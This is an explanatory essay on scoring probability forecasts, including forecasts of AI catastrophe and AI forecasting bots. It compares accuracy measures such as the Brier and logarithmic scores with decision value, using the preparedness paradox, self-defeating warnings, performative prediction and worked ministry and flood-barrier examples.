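# Judging AI Forecasts by Their Value for Decisions

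## What it means for a forecast to be good

A probability forecast is a number that a person or model gives for how likely a future event is, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a bank fails within the year. Meteorologists, epidemiologists and economists have long made such forecasts. More recently, researchers and executives have made them about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares a 25% estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with expert estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These estimates cover different dates and slightly different events,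 but the forecasters plainly disagree.

Forecasts of danger can be hard to score because people often make them so that someone will act, and the action can prevent the danger. If an engineer warns that a town will flood, and the town builds a dike that holds, the engineer will have forecast a flood that didn't happen.

In the standard account, *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguishes a forecast's consistency (it matches what the forecaster really thinks), quality (it matches what then happens) and value (it helps someone who uses it make a better decision). Rain forecasts with higher quality usually have more value too, because forecasting rain doesn't affect whether it falls. But a warning can be valuable even if the event it predicts never happens, because people may act on the warning and prevent the event.

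### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

A single 30% forecast of rain is consistent with both a wet day and a dry day, so we usually judge forecasters on many forecasts. One criterion is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Forecasters are well calibrated at 20% if it rains on about 20 of every 100 days when they forecast a 20% chance of rain. If it rains on 40 of them, the 20% forecasts are too low.

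Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose it rains on three days out of ten. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a wedding. A second forecaster says 0% on five of the days, all of which stay dry, and 60% on the other five, three of which are wet. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has separated the safe days from the doubtful ones. Forecasters call this ability resolution.

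The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A 70% forecast of rain scores 0.09 if it rains, because the gap is 0.3, and 0.49 if it stays dry. In the ten-day example, the forecaster who always says 30% scores 0.21 and the colleague scores 0.12. Someone who says 50% about everything scores 0.25 whatever happens (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*), which makes 0.25 a useful benchmark. Brier's original formula for weather forecasts (*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, 1950) also counts the gap for "no rain", so older papers sometimes give scores twice as large.

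Squaring the gap makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule: forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe.

Murphy later showed how to take the score apart. In the form that Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives, it equals the calibration error, minus the resolution, plus a term for the uncertainty of the events themselves. That last term is largest when the event happens half the time and zero when it always or never happens. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, works through an example with 64 forecasts:

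| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Times the event happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| 25% | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| 75% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 100% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

This forecaster is exactly right at 75% but too sure at both ends. For example, two of the eight "impossible" events happened. The calibration error is small, at 0.012. Resolution is 0.061 and uncertainty is 0.249, and the three combine to a Brier score of 0.199. Most of the score comes from the uncertainty term, which depends only on how often the event happens. Unlike a weather forecaster, a forecaster whose warnings people act on influences how often the event happens, and the usual theory leaves this case out. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, trace the omission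 to a 1956 paper on scoring, which assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event.

### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

Once people can react, "the probability of disaster" has more than one meaning. An unconditional forecast gives the probability that the disaster will happen, taking into account how people will respond. A conditional forecast gives a separate probability for each response someone might choose. The philosopher of science Eric Winsberg calls these prediction and projection, respectively, and illustrates them with a pandemic. A hospital manager deciding how many intensive care beds to prepare wants a prediction, while a government choosing between public health measures wants a projection for each measure.

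The default risk is the probability of the event if nobody takes any new protective action. This conditional probability is especially important for warnings. Most alarming figures are default risks, even if their publishers don't call them that.

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Report 9* (2020), which projected the course of the Covid-19 epidemic under different policies. According to the summary in Axios' *Dire new report forces U.S. and U.K. to change course* (2020), 510,000 people in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States could die without extreme action. Both governments quickly changed their strategies. The epidemic then did not follow the projected course, and critics called the model too pessimistic.

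van Basshuysen, White and colleagues (2021), in *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic*, reply that this criticism compares the wrong things. The high figures were conditional on governments taking no measures against the epidemic at all, and governments then took strong ones. By prompting the change, the modellers influenced which of their projections the real epidemic would come to resemble, and this did nothing to make the other projections inaccurate.

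The reply is correct, but it doesn't show that the high figures were accurate. Winsberg looks at places that came closer to the default, such as Sweden and Florida, which used fairly mild measures, and finds that the Imperial models appear too pessimistic there as well. Defenders can point out that the report's worst figures assumed that governments would impose no controls and that people would not change their habits voluntarily, a combination the report itself called unlikely. Winsberg accepts this but calls the proviso extremely convenient, since no population kept its habits unchanged while a new disease spread.

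A default risk needs a careful description of the default. "The government does nothing new" and "nobody changes their behaviour at all" are different conditions, and the risk can be very different under each. The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that some of the disagreement about AI risk arises because one person silently assumes strict regulation and heavy spending on safety while another assumes neither. The post has no data on how much of the disagreement this explains, but asking forecasters to state their conditions would be an easy way to find out.

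### The ministry example

A self-defeating forecast is one whose announcement makes the predicted event less likely. If the forecast was unconditional, people's reaction to it can make it wrong. If it gave the default risk, meaning the risk if nobody reacts, the reaction doesn't change its accuracy but does prevent anyone from checking it directly. This makes self-defeating forecasts hard to score, as an invented example with simple numbers shows.

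Without new protection, a ministry faces a 30% chance of a disaster that would cost 100 units. A safeguard that costs 10 units would cut the chance to 5%. One forecaster announces 30% and another announces 2%. The ministry believes the first and buys the safeguard, and no disaster occurs.

The first forecaster's gap of 0.30 gives a Brier score of 0.09. The rival's gap of 0.02 gives a score of 0.0004, which is better by a factor of more than 200.

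Yet the first forecast was more useful. The expected cost of a choice is its average cost, with each possible loss weighted by its probability. With the safeguard, the ministry pays 10 units for certain and has a 5% chance of losing 100, an expected cost of 15. Without it, the expected cost is 30. If the ministry had believed the rival, it would have expected the safeguard to save less than 2 units, so it would have declined to pay 10 and doubled its expected cost.

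Once the safeguard is in place, the true chance is 5%, which is much nearer to the rival's 2% than to the first forecaster's 30%, so the rival did not win by luck. Over many repetitions of the same episode, the rival would average about 0.05 and the first forecaster about 0.11. The first forecaster does worse because the ministry acted on the first forecaster's forecast. If the ministry never acted, the first forecaster would average 0.21 and the rival 0.29.

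An alarming forecast can also lead to a bad decision. If the default risk had really been 2%, a forecaster who announced 30% would have persuaded the ministry to waste most of its 10 units. Winsberg makes this objection to praising modellers for doomsday figures that change behaviour. Changing behaviour has downsides, and people need accurate models to judge whether the benefits outweigh them.

### The preparedness paradox

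After the quiet year, someone in parliament will probably ask why the ministry spent the money. Concluding from the absence of harm that the preparation was unnecessary is a mistake known as the preparedness paradox. *Mechanics of pandemics* (Contreras, Dönges and colleagues, 2026) describes the epidemiological version, called the "prevention paradox". When a disease is severe enough to overwhelm hospitals at low infection rates, a successful policy has to keep infections very low, so most people know nobody who is ill and may think the policy was an overreaction. The mistake can also make people less willing to act on the next warning. Van Basshuysen and colleagues think it possible that controversy over the Imperial projections contributed to the British government's reluctance to order the short second lockdown its scientific advisers were calling for in autumn 2020.

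A quiet year doesn't prove that a precaution worked, either. People who buy a useless precaution against an imaginary danger will also see a quiet year, and they can always claim that the precaution was the reason.

In the ministry's case, a quiet year is weak evidence about which forecaster is right. If the first forecaster is right about the default risk, the chance of a quiet year with the safeguard in place is 95%. If the rival is right, and the safeguard removes the same share of the smaller risk, the chance is about 99.7%. The quiet year therefore favours the rival by a ratio of only 1.05 to 1, which should hardly change anyone's mind. Without the safeguard, the ratio would have been 1.4 to 1, which is still modest but a good deal more informative. A safeguard that reduces a risk thus also makes it harder to learn how large the risk was. This difficulty is central to disputes about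 the year 2000 computer problem and the ozone layer, and people trying to settle them have had to look for evidence beyond the absence of a disaster.

### When no single announcement can be right

In the all-or-nothing version of the example, the ministry buys either the whole safeguard or none of it. The first forecaster could not have solved the problem in this version by anticipating the purchase and announcing 5%, the true chance once the safeguard was in place.

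Suppose the ministry takes the announced figure as the default risk and expects the safeguard to remove five-sixths of it, as in going from 30% to 5%. A safeguard that removed the whole risk would be worth its cost at any risk above 10%, the ratio of that cost to the loss it prevents. This one leaves a sixth of the risk in place, so the threshold rises to 12%. At that figure, the ministry expects to cut the risk by 10 percentage points, which is worth 10 units, exactly what the safeguard costs. It therefore acts only if the announced figure is above 12%.

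If the forecaster announces a figure above 12%, the ministry acts and the chance falls to 5%. If the figure is below 12%, the ministry does nothing and the chance stays at 30%. At exactly 12% the ministry could do either, but the chance will still be 5% or 30%. So no number the forecaster announces will be true once it is announced, however much the forecaster knows.

In a starker version from Boeken and colleagues, policymakers impose social distancing if the announced chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. Many cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it, so again no announced probability matches the result.

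No announced figure can be correct here because the ministry's behaviour changes suddenly. A reader's comment under the post on self-defeating predictions explains that if the true chance changed smoothly with the announced one, at least one figure would remain correct after people had reacted to it (a self-consistent forecast). Boeken and colleagues instead have the forecaster announce a conditional forecast, such as "30% without the safeguard, 5% with it". This is correct whichever the ministry chooses, so long as the announcement affects the danger only through that choice. The ministry also doesn't have to guess what the safeguard will do.

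People hold four broad views on how to judge such forecasts. Some would judge them by accuracy alone, meaning how well the stated probabilities match what happens, including the effects of people's reactions to the forecast. Others would judge them by how much they improve decisions, which would rank the ministry's first forecaster well above the rival. A third group wants forecasters to give the probability of the outcome under each possible response, and would judge them by the accuracy of each of those probabilities. Sceptics doubt that anyone can estimate the probability of something like an AI catastrophe well enough to guide policy.

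## Judging forecasts by their accuracy

People who judge forecasts by accuracy alone would rank the ministry's first forecaster below the rival, whose 2% was closer to the true chance once the safeguard was in place. They would leave it to the ministry to judge whether it spent its money well.

One reason to judge forecasts by their accuracy is that if forecasters may excuse a failed prediction by pointing to the good it did, hardly any prediction can count against them. Someone could predict a catastrophe every year and, each time it didn't happen, claim that the warning had prevented it. To rule this out, the forecaster and the audience can agree beforehand on an event, a date, a probability and a scoring formula. Supporters of accuracy also argue mathematically that, under the right formula, forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by announcing anything other than what they believe.

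### Why the formula matters

The simplest score is the unsquared gap between the probability and the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that a flood has a 30% chance and announces some probability p. The gap is 1 − p if the flood comes and p if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p, or 0.3 + 0.4p. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster should announce 0% and expect 0.30, because the honest answer of 30% would give 0.42. The same is true of any belief below 50%, so a government that paid forecasters by this score would reward them for announcing 0% for every danger they thought less likely than not.

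Squaring the gap removes the temptation. Let q be the probability that the forecaster believes and p the one they announce. The expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term on the right depends only on the belief, so the announcement can't change it. The first is a square, which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. Forecasters therefore expect their best score when they announce what they believe, which makes the Brier score a proper scoring rule. It is "strictly" proper because every other announcement has a worse expected score. A forecaster whose belief is 30% expects a score of 0.21 from announcing 30%, and 0.25 from announcing either 10% or 50%.

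Many other rules are proper too. The best known is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Lower is again better. The expected score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), and setting its slope to zero gives p = q once more. The two rules differ mainly in how they treat a forecaster who was nearly certain and wrong:

| Probability given to an event that then happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
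|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores makes a large difference for rare disasters. If the true chance is 1% and a forecaster says 0.1%, the tenfold error worsens the expected Brier score by less than 1% and the expected logarithmic score by about a quarter. People who care about the difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance of catastrophe therefore have a reason to prefer the logarithmic score. However, a single careless forecast of 0% can permanently ruin a forecaster's logarithmic score, so organisers who use it often forbid forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

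### Holding experts to account

The psychologist Philip Tetlock became the best-known advocate of scoring forecasts after spending about two decades collecting predictions from political experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that the experts were, on average, no more accurate than simple rules such as extrapolating the recent trend. Their reputations had not suffered, largely because their predictions were seldom definite enough to be wrong. Phrases like "a serious possibility" fit almost any outcome. When the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant by those words in a 1951 estimate about an attack on Yugoslavia, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

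Tetlock also catalogued the excuses experts made once the outcome was known. Some said they had been right except about the timing, or that the event had very nearly happened. Others said they had made "the right mistake", meaning it was better to overestimate a threat than to miss it. That may be a good defence, and it is the one the ministry's first forecaster would use. But Tetlock found that experts used such arguments much more readily when they had been wrong than when they had been right. A numerical score puts the error on record before anyone starts to explain it, though the excuse may still be valid.

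Another advantage of a public score is that people can accept it without sharing any values. To show that the ministry's first forecaster was more useful, people have to agree on what the disaster and the safeguard would cost, and those who disagree about regulating AI disagree about exactly such figures. They can still agree on whether an AI system won a gold medal in a mathematics contest by a given date, and therefore on who forecast it better. Values do affect which questions and scoring rule people choose, but they make those choices openly and before anybody knows who will benefit.

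### What scoring has shown about AI

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, tried to bring this discipline to disputes about catastrophe. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in short-term forecasting tournaments, and the others were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, and finally debated in mixed groups before forecasting again. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

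According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median specialist's final forecasts were a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster's were 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Specialists in AI put the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers had offered money for persuading others.

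The organisers also tried rewarding people for predicting what the other participants would say, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 for decades or collect a reward for correctly forecasting extinction. People who predicted the others' answers well tended to give lower probabilities of disaster. This is weak evidence at best that the lower probabilities are more accurate, since someone can know what other participants think without knowing anything about the future.

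By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) scored these short-run forecasts and found that both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

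| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat the Olympiad as a single yes-or-no question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the specialists' 8.6% has a score of 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The logarithmic scores, 3.8 and 2.5, show more clearly that the specialists were less wrong.

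Four results are a small sample, and they probably share a cause, since a general speed-up in AI would raise all four. But earlier contests had similar results. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt organised a forecasting contest in 2021 that included MATH and MMLU, and forecasters underestimated progress both then and in a follow-up contest for 2023.

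Specialists expected faster change than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This suggests that the specialists did not do better on AI simply because they understood technology better. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median specialist 0.60 million.

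Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups did much better than a sample of the educated public. Neither group beat a simple formula that assumed no change, or one that continued the existing trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the formula that continued the trend. Tetlock had found much the same result among political experts 20 years earlier.

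The correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero, so the scores did not show whether to believe the people who worry about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that accuracy so far gives limited evidence about whose long-term views deserve more trust.

One reason is that the forecasters most and least concerned about AI mostly expected the same near future. They agreed to a surprising degree on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage from the tournament report that a reader quotes under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published version of the results, that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest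 that people on both sides may have looked for evidence to confirm their views, and done so more freely when a bad score was less likely to embarrass them. The pattern is also consistent with the two sides agreeing about what AI will do over the next few years but disagreeing about where it leads.

On either reading, scoring near-term forecasts will settle little. In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought worried and sceptical forecasters together to find short-run questions whose answers would reduce their disagreement. The two groups' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI were roughly 20 percentage points apart. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow that gap by about one percentage point.

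### AI systems as forecasters

The same scoring methods apply to AI forecasts. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a series called FutureEval in which AI forecasting programs ("bots") and professional forecasters answer the same questions. According to Metaculus, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions in the spring 2026 round, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, and the organisers hid their answers from the bots. The organisers then compared the professionals with the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals did not answer, using each group's combined forecast (the median, for yes-or-no questions).

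*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's score against the professionals for each round of this comparison. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Round | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

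Metaculus derives these points from the logarithmic score. A deficit of 20 means that the professionals gave about a fifth more probability than the bots to what happened on a typical yes-or-no question. A deficit of 0.26 is close to nothing, and two equally good teams would very often end up at least that far apart by luck (p = 0.935). The best people still have an edge. When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals took the top four places, whereas in spring nine of the ten had finished ahead of every bot.

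Results on a separate benchmark are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, and that one ranked above them on questions from prediction markets. This comparison is rougher than Metaculus's because the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from them.

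This is close to an ideal case for judging forecasts by their accuracy. A few hundred questions were enough to reveal a large change in what AI systems can do, and nobody had to trust a company's claims or decide what the forecasts were useful for. It worked because the questions had answers within months and the bots' forecasts didn't affect the outcomes, such as how many cars Tesla built.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

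The proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumes that the forecaster's belief q stays fixed while the announced probability p varies. The proof fails if announcing p changes the chance of the event. John McCarthy's 1956 paper on scoring assumed that this does not happen, as Boeken and colleagues point out.

Such cases are common. Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, give the example of American school districts that use software to estimate which pupils are unlikely to graduate. If the software correctly identifies a high-risk pupil and the school then helps that pupil graduate, the prediction will look like an error. Hospitals similarly identify patients who seem likely to be readmitted soon after going home and try to prevent it.

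Predictions can also bring about what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares the readmission example with models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Scoring both models only on whether their predictions came true would penalise the one that kept people out of hospital and reward the one that may have hastened deaths.

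Computer scientists study these cases under the name performative prediction. Their basic tool is a function that gives the probability of each outcome under each possible announcement. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the underlying worry to a 1928 thesis by the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public's reaction can make them wrong.

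In 1954 two papers answered Morgenstern, one by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and the other by Herbert Simon, on election polls. They showed that a forecaster can allow in advance for people's reaction to the forecast, provided that a small change in the announcement makes only a small change in what happens.

A forecast of a single probability p is self-consistent if r(p) = p, where r(p) is the true chance of the event after someone announces p. Such a forecast exists whenever r changes continuously. The difference r(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0, because no chance is below zero, and it can't be positive at p = 1, because no chance is above one. Since the difference also changes continuously, it must equal zero at some p from 0 to 1.

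The all-or-nothing ministry had no such forecast, because its behaviour jumped at 12%. Suppose instead that the chance of its buying the safeguard equals the announced figure p, perhaps because a divided cabinet votes on it and a more alarming figure wins over more ministers. The overall risk is then

0.05p + 0.30(1 − p) = 0.30 − 0.25p.

Setting this equal to p gives 1.25p = 0.30, so p = 0.24. If the forecaster announces 24%, the ministry buys the safeguard 24% of the time and the disaster happens 24% of the time, so the forecast is well calibrated.

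The ministry still does badly. Its expected cost is 15 with the safeguard and 30 without it, for an average of 0.24 × 15 + 0.76 × 30 = 26.4.

A defender of accuracy can fairly blame the ministry, because a cabinet that hears 24%, twice the threshold for buying, and usually votes no is making a mistake. But the forecast hasn't helped much either. The ministry needs to compare 30% with 5%, and it can't work out either number from 24% without also knowing how the forecaster expected the cabinet to vote.

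### Calibration without information

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon proved that self-consistent forecasts exist but gave no practical way of finding them. A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react can't write down r(p) and use it to solve for a self-consistent forecast. Perdomo shows that calibrated forecasts can always be found efficiently, even when reactions are unknown and discontinuous.

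One version of the method works by correcting past errors. For each figure the forecaster might announce in a new case, they look back at similar cases where they announced a similar figure. If the event happened more often than they had said, the figure is too low, and if it happened less often, the figure is too high. They choose a figure at which the past errors cancel out. If the errors still suggest going higher at 100%, they announce 100%, and if the errors still suggest going lower at 0%, they announce 0%. After many rounds they have a list of forecasting rules, one from each round, and they pick one at random for every new case. The remaining calibration error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so a hundred times as much data leaves about a tenth of the error. The method is often no harder than learning to forecast something that doesn't react to the forecast.

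The forecaster copes with sudden jumps by choosing between forecasts at random. Suppose it tells the all-or-nothing ministry 11.9% on 28% of occasions and 12.1% on the other 72%. After the lower figure, the ministry does nothing and the risk is 30%. After the higher one, it buys the safeguard and the risk is 5%. Overall, the disaster happens 0.28 × 30% + 0.72 × 5% = 12% of the time. Both forecasts round to 12%, so anyone who checks them in whole percentages will find that they match the frequency of the disaster exactly.

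An auditor who sorted the forecasts by tenths of a percentage point would find that neither figure was close to right. In Perdomo's corresponding example, the guarantee covers only checks that treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. The ministry treats 11.9% and 12.1% very differently, so it is better placed than the auditor to notice the problem.

That example also shows that calibration can have little value. Suppose the true chance is one percentage point higher than announced after any announcement up to 50%, and one point lower after any announcement above 50%, so no announcement is exactly right. A forecaster who announces 50% half the time and very slightly more than 50% the other half is calibrated for practical purposes, and the event happens about half the time. But the forecasts are useless for telling one occasion from another. In Murphy's decomposition, the calibration error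 and the resolution are both about zero, and the Brier score is 0.25.

Announcing 0% every time would do far better, because the event would then happen 1% of the time, for a Brier score of 0.01. Announcing 100% would do equally well, since the event would then happen 99% of the time. A forecaster can therefore get an excellent score by making the event more predictable. If the event is a bank failure, the announcement that saves the bank gets the same score as the one that ruins it.

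Kim and Perdomo describe this as a tension between forecasting an outcome and steering people towards a better one. In the version of the ministry example where the chance of buying equals the announced figure, the two aims pull a long way apart:

| Announced figure | Risk that follows | Expected Brier score | Ministry's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.300 | 30 |
| 24% | 24% | 0.182 | 26.4 |
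| 28.3% | 22.9% | 0.180 | 25.8 |
| 100% | 5% | 0.950 | 15 |

Researchers call the self-consistent figure of 24% performatively stable, because no other figure would have scored better given the risk that follows the announcement. The performatively optimal figure, which has the best expected score once each announcement has had its effect, is 28.3%. The difference in score is small, but it means that the forecaster does best by announcing a figure they know to be too high, so the Brier score no longer rewards honesty. Announcing 100% costs the ministry least, but it gets by far the worst score in the table.

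The best reply from defenders of accuracy is that a forecaster who says 100% because it will do the most good is no longer forecasting, and a ministry that finds out will discount the next warning. Fybish and Susnjak report a similar worry from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi, who thinks that welcoming the influence of predictions may let values shape models in ways that damage their credibility. Khosrowi is equally wary of trying to cancel out that influence, since this may lose its benefits.

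None of this weakens the case for judging forecasts by accuracy when the answer doesn't depend on the forecast, as with Tesla's deliveries. A ministry could reasonably check a forecaster's record on such questions before trusting a warning. For warnings of AI catastrophe, though, it would learn little from that record, because the tournament's correlations were near zero.

When people act on warnings, a commitment to accuracy still rules out announcing 100%, but it doesn't settle whether to announce the unconditional 24% or the default risk of 30%. Someone checking calibration against events would pass a forecaster who announces 24% but not one who announces 30%, because the disaster happens only 22.5% of the time after a 30% announcement. But a ministry deciding whether to spend 10 units on a safeguard needs to know the default risk.

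## Judging forecasts by the decisions they improve

In the running example, the ministry cuts its expected cost from 30 to 15 by believing the forecaster with the worse Brier score. People who judge forecasts by their decision value think this difference should count for more than the scores, because ministries consult forecasters to make better choices.

Even an accurate forecast has no value, by Murphy's definition, if nobody uses it or if people would have made the same decisions without it. Murphy also warned that value doesn't rise in a straight line with quality, and may even fall while a single measure of quality improves. A simple model that meteorologists use shows how this can happen.

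### The cost–loss rule

Suppose a riverside town can put up flood barriers at a cost of C. If the river floods while the barriers are down, the town loses L. If they are up, it loses nothing. The town hears that the chance of a flood is p. With the barriers up it pays C whatever happens, and with them down it expects to lose pL. Putting them up is therefore the cheaper choice when pL > C, or

p > C/L.

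The fraction on the right is the cost–loss ratio. If the barriers cost 2 and a flood costs 10, the ratio is 0.2, and the town should act on any forecast above 20%. A driver who can save a car by parking it uphill has a ratio close to zero and should act on almost any warning. A factory that would have to stop production may need a forecast above 60%. The threshold is higher when protection removes only part of the danger, which is why the ministry's was 12% rather than 10%.

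A forecast can improve the town's choice only by moving the town's estimate of the chance from one side of the ratio to the other. The value of information is the expected cost of the best choice without it, minus the expected cost of choosing with it. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value, as Levinstein notes in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017). This holds for people who interpret the information correctly, because they can always ignore it and will change their plans only when they expect the change to help.

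### Two forecasters with nearly the same score

Suppose the river floods in ten out of 100 periods. The barriers protect the town but don't stop the river from rising, so everyone can see afterwards whether the river flooded.

Forecaster A says 10% in every period. These forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.090. But 10% is below the town's ratio of 20%, so the town never puts up the barriers and loses 10 in each of the ten floods, for a total of 100.

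Forecaster B gives an 85% chance of a flood in 20 of the periods and a 1% chance in the other 80. The river floods in nine of the 20 and one of the 80. B is badly calibrated, because the river floods only 45% of the time when B says 85%. B's Brier score is 0.091, very slightly worse than A's. A town that follows B puts up the barriers 20 times, at a cost of 40, and loses 10 in the flood that B missed, for a total cost of 50.

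A town that knew only how often the river floods would also leave the barriers down and lose 100, so A's forecasts are worth nothing to it. With perfect forecasts, the town would put up the barriers ten times at a total cost of 20, so the largest possible saving is 80. B's forecasts save 50, or 62.5% of that. The town should be willing to pay B up to half a unit per period.

Murphy's decomposition explains why the scores tie. B's calibration error of 0.032 and resolution of 0.031 almost cancel out, and both are zero for A. But only resolution matters to this town, which puts up its barriers when the forecast is above 20%. It would do so whether B's forecast was 85% or a better-calibrated 45%.

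B's fault is easy to correct, and B then clearly beats A on accuracy. Replacing each 85% with 45% and each 1% with 1.25% lowers B's Brier score to 0.059. A town that keeps records can make this correction itself, but it can't do anything similar with A's forecasts, because they don't distinguish one period from another. Still, the uncorrected scores didn't show that B's forecasts could halve the town's costs while A's couldn't help at all.

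The result also depends on the cost of the barriers and the loss from a flood. The next table gives the town's total cost over the 100 periods for different barrier costs, with the loss from a flood kept at 10.

| Cost of barriers | Cost–loss ratio | Following A | Following B | Following corrected B | Perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 50 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 20% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 |
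| 4 | 40% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| 6 | 60% | 100 | 130 | 100 | 60 |
| 9 | 90% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90 |

When the barriers cost 6, following B is worse than having no forecast. The town believes B's 85%, spends 120 on barriers and still loses 10 in the flood that B missed. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which applies to people who interpret information correctly. A town that knew B's record would treat 85% as 45%, leave the barriers down, and be no worse off than with A.

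### How an accuracy score measures value

The statistician Mark Schervish showed in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that accuracy and value are closely related standards. Apart from some uninteresting exceptions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the losses that people with different cost–loss ratios would suffer by following the forecast.

The Brier score is the easiest case. Suppose people's cost–loss ratios q are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each person would lose one unit in a flood. A forecaster announces a probability p of a flood, and everyone whose ratio is below p buys protection.

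If there is no flood, each person who bought protection has wasted q. Adding up this waste for ratios from 0 to p gives

∫₀ᵖ q dq = p²/2.

If there is a flood, the people with ratios above p lose one unit when they could have paid q, so each is worse off by 1 − q than someone who knew the flood was coming. Adding this up for ratios from p to 1 gives

∫ₚ¹ (1 − q) dq = (1 − p)²/2.

Doubling both results gives p² if the event doesn't happen and (1 − p)² if it does, which is the Brier score. The score is therefore twice the crowd's average regret, where regret is the loss a person would have avoided with perfect foresight.

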